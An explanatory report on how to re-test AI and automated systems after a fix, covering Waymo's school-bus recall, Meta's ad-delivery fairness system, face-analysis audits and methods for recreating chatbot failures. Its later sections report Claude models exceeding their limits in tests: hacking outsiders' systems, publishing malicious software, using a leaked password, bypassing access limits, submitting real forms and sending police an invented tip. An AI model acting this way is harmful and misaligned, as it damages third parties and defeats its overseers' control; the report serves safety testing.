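Waymo's engineers identified a cause in October, which the company later described in a filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo programs its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo installed an urgent update on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called successful validation, which it did not describe in the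 filing.

On 5 November, the first day of the rollout, Waymo also wrote to assure the Austin school district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district replied on 20 November that five of the 19 violations had occurred since that letter (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall.

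The five violations cast more doubt on the letter than on the update. All of them took place by 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the rollout, so the cars involved may still have had the old software. Only Waymo knew which version each car was running.

The rollout does not explain the violations that followed. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* reported a violation on 1 December, citing the district's police chief. On 19 December a car slowed but did not stop as an adult and a child crossed the street to a bus. By then the local station KXAN had counted at least 22 violations, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. By mid-January the district had confirmed 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles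 Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Austin's figures are only just compatible with that. The district put the autumn rate at 1.5 violations a week, and it recorded five more in the roughly eight weeks from the end of the rollout to mid-January. Schools would have been closed for about three of those weeks, for Thanksgiving and the winter holiday, which leaves roughly one violation per school week. The old rate would have led to about eight violations in that time, but even at that rate there would be five or fewer about one time in five by chance. The update may therefore have cut the rate by a third or had no effect.

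Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December, for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had finished updating them three weeks earlier, so the recall recorded a defect and its remedy without changing the cars any further. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service around schools.

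Waymo may also have defined the fault too narrowly. It tied 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. By then Austin had filmed 19 violations, beginning in August, and Atlanta's public schools had reported six going back to May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Some of these happened before the release that Waymo blamed had reached most of its cars. If they had another cause, cars would still have passed stopped school buses after an update that fully fixed the fault.

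#### Four hours in a parking lot

In early December Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, offered Waymo his buses and a parking lot for further tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. For four hours, his staff did whatever Waymo's people asked. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that "after that, they had another two or three violations".

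Waymo told The Independent that the session was a "collaborative data collection" on light patterns and conditions, and nobody seems to have said beforehand what result would count as a pass, so it is hard to call it a re-test that gave false comfort. Varying the buses was sensible if the cars had trouble recognising some arrangements of lights. But the session was far too small to check the fix. If a car wrongly passes one bus in several hundred, two cars would probably get through four hours without a mistake even if nobody had fixed them. A parking lot also lacks the cross streets and impatient drivers of the places where the violations occurred.

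Waymo kept driving on the streets during school hours, so the real re-test took place there. By contrast, in November 2026, after California barred its cars from the state's freeways for entering construction zones, Waymo stopped freeway driving throughout the United States while it worked on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

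#### The incident of 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people far away advise a car when its software is uncertain. After another car went by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed.

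This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The board has not determined a cause, and nobody has explained why the agent said no. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

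A test of the driving software alone would probably have passed this encounter, because the car stopped, stayed stopped while others broke the law, and asked the agent the right question. In a simulation, an engineer has to supply the agent's reply and would naturally supply the correct one, so the failure appears only when the test includes the agent. The recalled fault doesn't seem to have played any part either, since the car moved off after a person answered and not, as far as the NTSB's account goes, because it calculated that it was in the way.

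To re-test the whole product, Waymo could mix recorded views of school buses, some with signals on and some without, into its agents' ordinary work and count the wrong answers. OpenAI could similarly hide an old account among the cases its reviewers handle. Waymo could also check what a car does when the agent says no but the car's cameras show a stop arm. A driver who had stopped for a bus would be expected to look again if a passenger said it was fine to go.

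#### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, a step it takes when it doubts that a recall has cured the defect. NHTSA first investigated what was wrong with the cars, and it is now examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that came after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Like a re-test, the query is meant to check whether the fix worked, but NHTSA is relying on past incidents rather than a controlled trial, and it began almost a year after the update. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy failed, though it can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall.

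NHTSA said in the filing that it acted because most of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said the fix was complete. The weekly rate may still have fallen. The school year had run for about three months before that date, and nearly three times as many weeks of school followed it, so the later incidents could outnumber the earlier ones even if the rate had halved. The counts would show whether the rate fell, but NHTSA marked them confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. If the agency counted the 25 known violations in Austin and Atlanta from before the fix, at least 26 happened after it, and the public knows about only a few of those.

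Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This does not contradict NHTSA, because the agency is asking about an update from November 2025, and Waymo may have changed its software or its instructions to staff again during the winter.

How much the reply proves depends on how many school buses the cars met in that time. March to early November is about eight months, but school buses mostly stop running in summer. If Austin's 2026 school year began in mid-August, as the previous one did, after a summer break of ordinary length, those months included about 20 to 24 weeks of school. In 20 weeks, Austin alone would have recorded 30 or more violations at the autumn rate, or about 20 at the winter rate. If the count really was zero, that would be strong evidence that something had improved.

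Citations, however, are an indirect measure. A camera on the bus must film the car, the camera contractor's staff must pick out the clip, and the district's police must agree that it shows an offence before they post a citation to the owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. A district without cameras may issue none, even if cars pass its buses illegally. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin, where Reuters had reported 19 violations, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference.

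Waymo could strengthen its case by publishing how often its cars encounter school buses that have stopped with their signals on. In January it said that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, according to Insurance Journal (2026), but it did not say how many of those encounters involved stopped buses with their signals on. Monthly counts of these encounters and of violations would let anyone calculate the failure rate before and after each update. They would also help test Waymo's claim that its cars do better than people. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers, but those drivers also encounter far more buses than Waymo's cars do.

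### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lets advertisers choose an audience, but its own software decides which members of that audience see the ad. Earlier research had shown that this selection could skew an ad towards one race or gender even when the advertiser had targeted everyone equally. In 2022 Meta settled with the US Department of Justice over alleged discrimination in housing ads and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this system from outside the company in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

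Unlike xAI or OpenAI, Meta had accepted numerical targets. They rest on a measure called variance, which compares two breakdowns of users by gender or estimated race. The first covers everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria, weighted by how many ads of any kind each person saw in the past 30 days. The second covers the ad's impressions, meaning the occasions on which Meta showed that ad to somebody. The formula is

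variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Roughly speaking, Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience exactly.

The settlement limits how many housing ads may stray too far. For ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the targets are:

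| | Share of ads with variance of 10% or less | Share of ads with variance of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 91.7% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race | 81.0% | 61.0% |

An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks compliance every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse receives a table of figures from Meta, recalculates the variance and compares the results with the targets. It has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no ads of its own and learns nothing about costs. It can catch arithmetic errors but can do little to check whether Meta's figures are right.

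#### Switching the fix on and off

Meta applies the system automatically to any ad that an advertiser labels as housing, so Imana and colleagues ran each of their own ads twice, once with the label and once without. Advertisers must label real housing ads, so the researchers used six ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter records, with equal numbers of Black and White people and of men and women. Testing the six ads for two characteristics on three audiences produced 36 pairs.

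The fix did what the settlement required. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 relevant pairs without the fix, but with it the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender needed less correction, because it was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the fix.

This design avoids a weakness in the before-and-after test of ChatGPT for Teens, in which OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between rounds. Here both versions ran under the same Meta software and differed in their label. The match was not quite perfect because the two copies of an ad went to different people, to stop the copies from competing with each other, and other advertisers may have wanted one audience more than the other.

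The way the researchers calculated variance is a bigger weakness. Only Meta knows the exact make-up of the eligible audience, so the researchers estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with the fix switched on. Those ads were therefore bound to look fairly close to the target, and the calculation would not have shown if Meta's system was consistently steering towards the wrong mix. But the fix was clearly reducing the skew, because it brought ads for things as different as hair products and golf towards the same mix, which they did not reach without it.

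#### Why fewer people saw the ads

With the fix on, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 different people rose by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, since spending $20 to reach a tenth fewer people costs about 11% more per person.

This happens because Meta sells ad space through automatic auctions. Whenever it can show someone an ad, it holds an auction and bids on each advertiser's behalf. The Variance Reduction System raises the bid for people from a group that has seen too little of the ad, or lowers it for people from a group that has seen too much. Higher bids use up the advertiser's budget faster, and lower bids lose more auctions. Advertisers don't see the adjustment or its cost.

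The settlement's measure does not discourage this, because variance depends only on each group's share. If Meta showed an ad to half as many people in every group, the variance would stay the same. Meta's software tended to show the hair-product ad to Black women. With the fix on, the shares became more equal, but in four of six pairs both of the groups being compared saw less of the ad.

Counting impressions instead of people can also hide unequal delivery. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women each receive half of the impressions, so delivery is equal by this measure.

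The targets also count every ad equally, regardless of how many impressions it gets. They allow 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit for race. The researchers used 32,867 political ads as a stand-in, because Meta publishes impression figures for them, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. Meta could therefore in theory meet its target while leaving most of what people see unchanged. The researchers did not find that Meta does this, and their own $20 ads were too small to show it.

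Some loss of reach might be acceptable in exchange for less discrimination, but Meta could have reduced discrimination while losing less reach. The researchers split the same $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did. Ordinary advertisers often lack the information to split an audience this way, but Meta already estimates users' race to run its own system.

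Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit. The researchers reran the hair-product ad, changing only its label. With no label, 60–65% of the people who saw it were Black. The figure fell to 43–44% when the ad was labelled as housing, close to the estimated target of 42%, but was 55–60% when it was labelled as employment or credit. These figures are imprecise because they come from a single ad shown to three audiences, but the fix worked much better where Meta had a legal target to meet. A tester who checked only housing ads, or accepted Meta's statement that it had extended the system, would have missed this difference.

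### Face analysis, 2017 to 2019

Two audits of face-analysis software provide an early example of a repeated test with a comparison group, though they are too old to show how the companies' current products perform. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that labelled photographs of faces as male or female. The researchers used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and calculated error rates separately by gender and skin type.

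The companies then released new versions. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested these versions on the same photographs, and they published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
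|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three of the named companies had improved. IBM had halved its error rate for darker-skinned women, but still misclassified about one in six.

The results for Amazon and Kairos make it much more likely that the audit prompted the named companies' improvement. Face analysis was advancing quickly in those years, so the named companies might have improved just as much without an audit. But if progress across the industry were the reason, Amazon and Kairos would probably also have had low error rates by 2018. Instead, their error rates were about the same as those of the named companies a year earlier. The comparison isn't conclusive, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and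 their error rates might have been even higher then. None of the chatbot tests after a fix had a comparison of this sort, such as a rival chatbot that had the same fault but no public scandal.

Using the same photographs both times made the two rounds comparable, but a company might have tuned its software to those faces. Testing with new faces avoids this problem and is an example of the held-out tests described in a later section. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues collected new photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. In October 2019 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. They tested several tasks, including guessing a person's age to within eight years. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups that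 each product handled best and worst.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |

On gender, Microsoft's improvement carried over to faces from outside the original audit. Amazon, which had done badly in 2018, also had almost no gap. It had released a new version after *Actionable Auditing* named it. Celebrity portraits may be easier to classify than photographs of politicians, but Clarifai's 19-point gap on the same portraits suggests that they were not easy for every system.

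The improvement did not extend to age, where the gap for Microsoft and Amazon was about 29 points and darker-skinned women fared worst. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to reduce disparities only on the tasks the auditors examine.

This is plausible, though the figures alone do not prove it. Nobody had measured the gap on age before the audits, so it may have shrunk too. Age is also harder to judge. Microsoft's software identified gender correctly 99.94% of the time, which leaves almost no room for a gap, but age only 74% of the time. Clarifai's software had a smaller gap on age than the audited companies' software, but it was right only 55% of the time overall. Each group contained just 20 people, photographed 20 times each. Software that misjudges a woman's age in one picture will probably do so in others, so a few individuals could account for much of the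 gap.

The finding is still a reason not to treat a good result on the audited task as evidence about the whole product. A police force that bought Microsoft's software in late 2019 because it had passed a re-test on gender would have learned little from that result about how well the software estimated a Black woman's age. Raji and colleagues also question whether companies should have been perfecting gender classification at all. It excludes people who are neither male nor female, and faults in face-analysis systems had locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts, so they could not start work.

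## How are the original failure conditions recreated?

The auditors of face-analysis software could use the same photographs twice because a photograph stays the same whatever the software makes of it. A conversation is harder to repeat. Each message depends on the reply before it, and the replies depend on an account, a history and a product that the company may have changed several times since. The tester has to:

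1. recover the record of the incident;
2. list the conditions that may have contributed to the harm;
3. decide which of them the test must match;
4. build the test;
5. run it on the old version, if that still exists, to confirm that the failure occurs.

In an invented case, a 15-year-old girl talks to a chatbot on her phone most nights from September to March. In the last week it advises her not to burden her mother with her feelings, and it helps her write a goodbye letter. She survives. In April the company retrains the model and announces a fix, and her family asks a researcher whether the chatbot would do the same again.

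### Recovering the record

The family can export the girl's chats, but the export probably leaves out which version of the model wrote each reply, what instructions it had, what the product had stored in its memory, and whether a filter or an employee flagged anything. Only the company has those records, and it may delete them on a schedule, so the researcher should ask for them early. She should also ask the company to keep a working copy of the old version.

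Companies can overlook things in their own records too. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests of its hacking ability. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did. Anthropic had found three of the incidents in July by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident in August while collecting files for METR, an outside investigator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

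Anthropic had also misread the record. In July it wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation, as Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning. By September the company thought Claude's reasoning was biased. It had shown the evidence from one incident, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.

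The mistake matters for a re-test because testers choose which conditions to reproduce based on what they think caused the failure. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistakenly believed the target was not real, better evidence should have stopped it. Anthropic returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

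### The version, the app and the account

If the harm happened in a phone app, the re-test should use the app too. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) made 420 multi-message attempts to get harmful content out of four companies' chatbots. ChatGPT produced it in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% through the consumer app. For Google's Gemini, the figures were 62% and 67%. Meta AI's app produced it in only 5%, because a filter blocked most attacks before the model could answer. If the researcher in the invented case used the API, she might therefore find a failure rate that was too high or about right, and she couldn't tell which.

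Even the gap for ChatGPT is hard to interpret. The app mostly ran a smaller model than the one Steel and colleagues had tested through the API, and sometimes ran a more powerful one, so either the app's protections or the change of model could explain the lower figure. For every run, a tester should record which model the app reports using.

The API is still useful for finding out which part of a product failed. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through the API, and each relaxed some of its filters so that the other could study the model itself.

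The age listed on the account may determine which protections apply. The account's history may determine what the chatbot remembers and, as the Youth AI Safety Institute argued about ChatGPT, whether a parent gets an alert. Language can matter too. When Steel and colleagues attacked one Gemini model, 77% of the attacks succeeded in English and 47% in French. The time of day is worth matching if the company uses a smaller model when demand is high, or if fewer employees review flagged chats at night. If staff are part of the product, as Waymo's remote agents are, the test has to include them.

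### Long conversations

Testers most often fail to match the length of the original conversations. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues note in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that newer tests of chatbots and mental health tend to use five turns, whereas harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 had talked to ChatGPT for months, with more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

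Evidence suggests that safeguards that work in short conversations weaken in long ones. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with the help of psychiatrists at Stanford. The chatbots often responded appropriately to a single clear statement of distress, but did much worse when symptoms emerged gradually over many messages. They missed warning signs and were easily diverted by side issues. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft reached a similar conclusion about its Bing chatbot in 2023 and temporarily capped session length.

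OpenAI has also published a comparison that comes close to a re-test. According to Morrin and colleagues, the company tested two versions of GPT-5 in conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version gave fewer desirable answers as the conversation got longer, while the October version stayed more consistent. A test of one or two messages would have missed most of the fault and most of the improvement.

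One reason for the weakening may be that an instruction has less effect as the model continues what it was doing. Anthropic went back to points in the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system outside the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between, and never without a reminder. These figures come from one model on one task, though Anthropic saw the same pattern in two of the other incidents.

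The software around a model also varies in how it handles long conversations. When a conversation gets too long for the model to take in, the software may replace the earlier parts with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It almost never said yes just before the second compaction, but said yes about 40% of the time just after it. A tester who pastes months of chat into a new window skips these summaries, so the model being tested may have more or less of the conversation available than the original did.

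### Deciding what must match

A tester can't match every condition, so they have to find out which ones made a difference. The best way is to change one at a time and see whether the failure rate changes. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. When Anthropic reran the model from a point in the transcript, it engaged with the company's systems in about 69% of runs. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A re-test of this incident therefore has to match the information the model had about permission.

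An outsider can rarely experiment on the old version like this, and has to match whatever plausibly mattered. In the invented case, the researcher's list might look like this:

| Condition | In the incident | In the re-test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Phone app | Same app, after the fix | Matched |
| Stated age | 15 | 15 | Matched |
| Parent's account | Not linked | Not linked | Matched |
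| Time of day | 11 p.m. to 2 a.m. | Same hours | Matched |
| Old model, for the baseline | January version in the app | January version through the API | Approximated |
| Age of account | Seven months | Six weeks | Approximated |
| Memory | On, with 40 stored notes | On, with similar notes built up in earlier chats | Approximated |
| Conversation length | 2,600 messages, 310 in the last chat | 500 messages, 300 in the last chat | Approximated |
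| User's state | Worsening over months | Tester follows a written course of decline | Approximated |
| Voice | Used on some nights | Text only | Missing |
| Company staff | Unknown whether anyone saw the chats | Unknown | Missing |

The approximations mostly make the test easier for the chatbot than the real case was. If it still helps with the letter after 500 messages on a six-week-old account, the researcher can conclude that the fix is not good enough. If it doesn't help, she has learned less, because the failure might take 2,600 messages to appear. She can get some idea of whether it does by running the test on accounts that are one day, two weeks and six weeks old. If the failure rate rises with the age of the account, she should expect a higher rate at seven months.

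The missing rows limit what she can conclude. She has no evidence about voice conversations, or about whether an employee would step in today.

### Three ways to repeat a conversation

The simplest method is to send the new version the girl's original messages, word for word and in order. The tester doesn't have to invent anything, and every version receives the same input. This works well when the harm came from a single message, as with many of Grok's posts, or when the user's messages didn't depend on the replies.

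Replaying the user's original messages stops working once the new version answers differently. Suppose the old chatbot offered a girl three opening lines for a letter, and she wrote, "The second one, but less angry." If the new chatbot has instead asked whether she is safe, her next message refers to nothing. The chatbot will probably ask what she means, and a scorer will record a harmless answer. From then on, the transcript records a conversation that no real person would have had. This can make the new version look either safer or more harmful than it is. A real girl might have responded to a refusal by saying that the letter was for a school play, but the script never tests that. Or a kind reply might have led her to talk to her mother, but the scripted girl gets worse regardless.

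A second method is to load the original conversation, including the old chatbot's replies, up to just before the harm, and let the new version write what comes next. This puts every version in the same difficult position, even one that might take a tester weeks to reach from scratch. It usually requires the API, because consumer apps do not let users write the chatbot's replies.

Anthropic did this with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But from a similar point in a different incident, involving an unreleased research model, Opus 5 almost never held back. If Anthropic had tested from only one of these saved points, it would have concluded either that Opus 5 had completely overcome the problem or that it had not improved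 at all. A tester should use several points, from more than one incident if possible.

Anthropic warns against reading these results as the probability that a new model would misbehave. The new model is continuing a conversation in which another model has already misbehaved, which may make it more likely to do the same, and on its own it might never have reached that point. Anthropic also sampled only one turn in most of these reruns, so a model that behaved well in that turn might have misbehaved in the next. The method shows only how the new version responds to a conversation that has already gone wrong. This matters in practice because a user who returns to an old chat after an update may put the new version in that position.

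The third method is to start a new conversation with a simulated user who has the same background and aims as the original one and responds to whatever the new version says. A person can play this user. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes testers who act as curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers, where possible on accounts with age protections switched on. Another AI model can play the user instead, which makes it practical to run hundreds of long conversations. One such system, SIM-VAIL, combines five kinds of psychiatric vulnerability with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief, though its conversations stop at ten turns.

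Of the three methods, only simulation tests a whole conversation, including whether the new version would let it go wrong in the first place. However, no two runs are alike, and the result depends on how hard the simulated user pushes. In Anthropic's simulations, an AI auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the company expects the measured failure rates to be higher than a fixed set-up would give. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy than the rates themselves, provided the tester uses the same simulated user, with the same instructions, before and after the fix.

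These methods can also be combined. The researcher could replay the girl's messages until the new chatbot's answer differs in substance, then have a simulated user continue the conversation. She could add saved points from the last week to see how the new version handles the worst moments.

### Checking the test on the old version

As with OpenAI's promised sycophancy test, a pass by the new version means little unless the old version fails. Anthropic's simulation of the hacking incidents met this requirement. In 150 runs, Mythos 5, the old model, took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Because the test made the old model fail so often, the lower rates are evidence of a real difference in behaviour.

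If the old version passes, either the tester has missed a condition or the failure was always rare. The incident is only one way the conversation could have gone. For example, Anthropic's research model stopped its attack once it had identified the target as real, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs.

Often the old version of the system no longer exists or belongs to someone else. Anthropic faced this problem when it built a simplified copy of an incident in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. None of Anthropic's released models repeated the attack, but that might have meant only that the test was too easy to pass. However, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that reward cheating carried out parts of the attack, so the test could at least catch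 a badly behaved model. A company that has deleted the faulty version of its product could do something similar by restoring the old instructions or switching off the new filter.

### Comparable risk

A re-test should give the system the same opportunity and pressure to do harm as in the original failure, and all its inputs should indicate the same consequences, without putting anyone in danger. For an image generator, a tester can upload a photograph of a colleague who has agreed to take part and tell the product that she objects. For a driverless car, a tester can use a dummy in place of a child beside a real school bus with its signals on.

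Testers can easily remove the conditions that led to the original failure by accident. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the rules. Its new simulation includes an impossible task, because a model that can finish its work honestly has little reason to break in anywhere. The model's uncertainty about what was real also mattered, so a cautious tester who warns it that a host is real removes one of the conditions that produced the failure. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded its malicious software by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

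The stakes are harder to preserve. In every run where Anthropic's models did severe harm, the models had written, correctly, that the systems, or at least the people, were fake. Anthropic can't tell how many of those runs would have gone the same way on real systems. A user message that sounds AI-written may be enough to give a simulation away. The safest tests tend to be the least convincing, though recorded pages, ordinary spelling mistakes and realistic delays all help.

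When a chatbot's user is in distress, how the response affects them also matters. Morrin and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, and that an abrupt refusal may itself do harm. A researcher using a simulated 15-year-old girl can record that the chatbot ended the conversation, but not whether a real girl would have lost sleep or felt abandoned, or what she would have done next.

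### When the test does the harm

Anthropic's hacking incidents happened by accident during tests. Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python code, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies checking new software, but one leaked a password that the model used to enter a live database. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July 2026, the day it began its review. It has since added a program that intervenes when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

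Less aggressive tests also caused problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a flaw in a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around access restrictions and evading limits on its web tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

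Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes three cases in which a model submitted forms it should not have. One model submitted a real government form after either the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had instructions to stop before the final step of another form, submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Haiku also sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to rule out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic found it more than two months later.

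In each case the model could reach the real form, and the only safeguard was its instructions or a practice copy. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and has moved some tests offline or ended them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. An offline test is less realistic in some ways, but in a re-test it can match the original conditions more closely. For example, saved copies of the web pages behind Grok 4's "MechaHitler" answers would recreate that failure better than a live search today.

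A tester who plays a would-be attacker could also bring the police to someone's home, because OpenAI's staff may now refer worrying cases to them. The tester should use an address where that can't happen and give a list of the test accounts to a lawyer or another trusted outsider, who can call off a false alarm without the company knowing in advance which users are tests.

The people who run the tests also need protection. Playing a suicidal child for hours, or reading hundreds of replies about self-harm, can distress anyone. Shorter shifts, access to a clinician and a rule that testers may stop at any time would help. An AI model can do much of the role-playing and scoring, as at Anthropic, but Anthropic could not check all of its AI scorers' decisions by hand and advises caution about rates that rest on a single scorer.

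A faithful copy of a conversation may expose the person who had it. Morrin and colleagues propose that consenting patients donate transcripts, and that researchers remove names, store identities separately and restrict access. In the invented case, the researcher can change the girl's name, school and town, but should keep her age and her quarrel with her mother because both may have shaped the replies. Pasting the original chats into the product would also return them to the company, which might use them to train the next model.

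#### Material that is illegal to make

Some failures are illegal to reproduce. In the UK, creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent has been a crime since 6 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*. Because the offence covers requests, a tester could break the law even if the product refused. Requesting images of a colleague who has actually consented should avoid this offence, whatever the prompt says about consent. But since 6 November, possessing certain other pornographic images, including realistic AI-generated ones, has also been illegal. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that a legitimate reason is a defence, but the person who has the image must prove it.

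There is no similar way round the law on child sexual abuse images, so Steel and colleagues left them out of their audit. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, announced that the British government was proposing a legal defence for testing AI models for this material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Passing the law would not be enough to protect testers, because ministers would still have to make regulations covering those they authorise.

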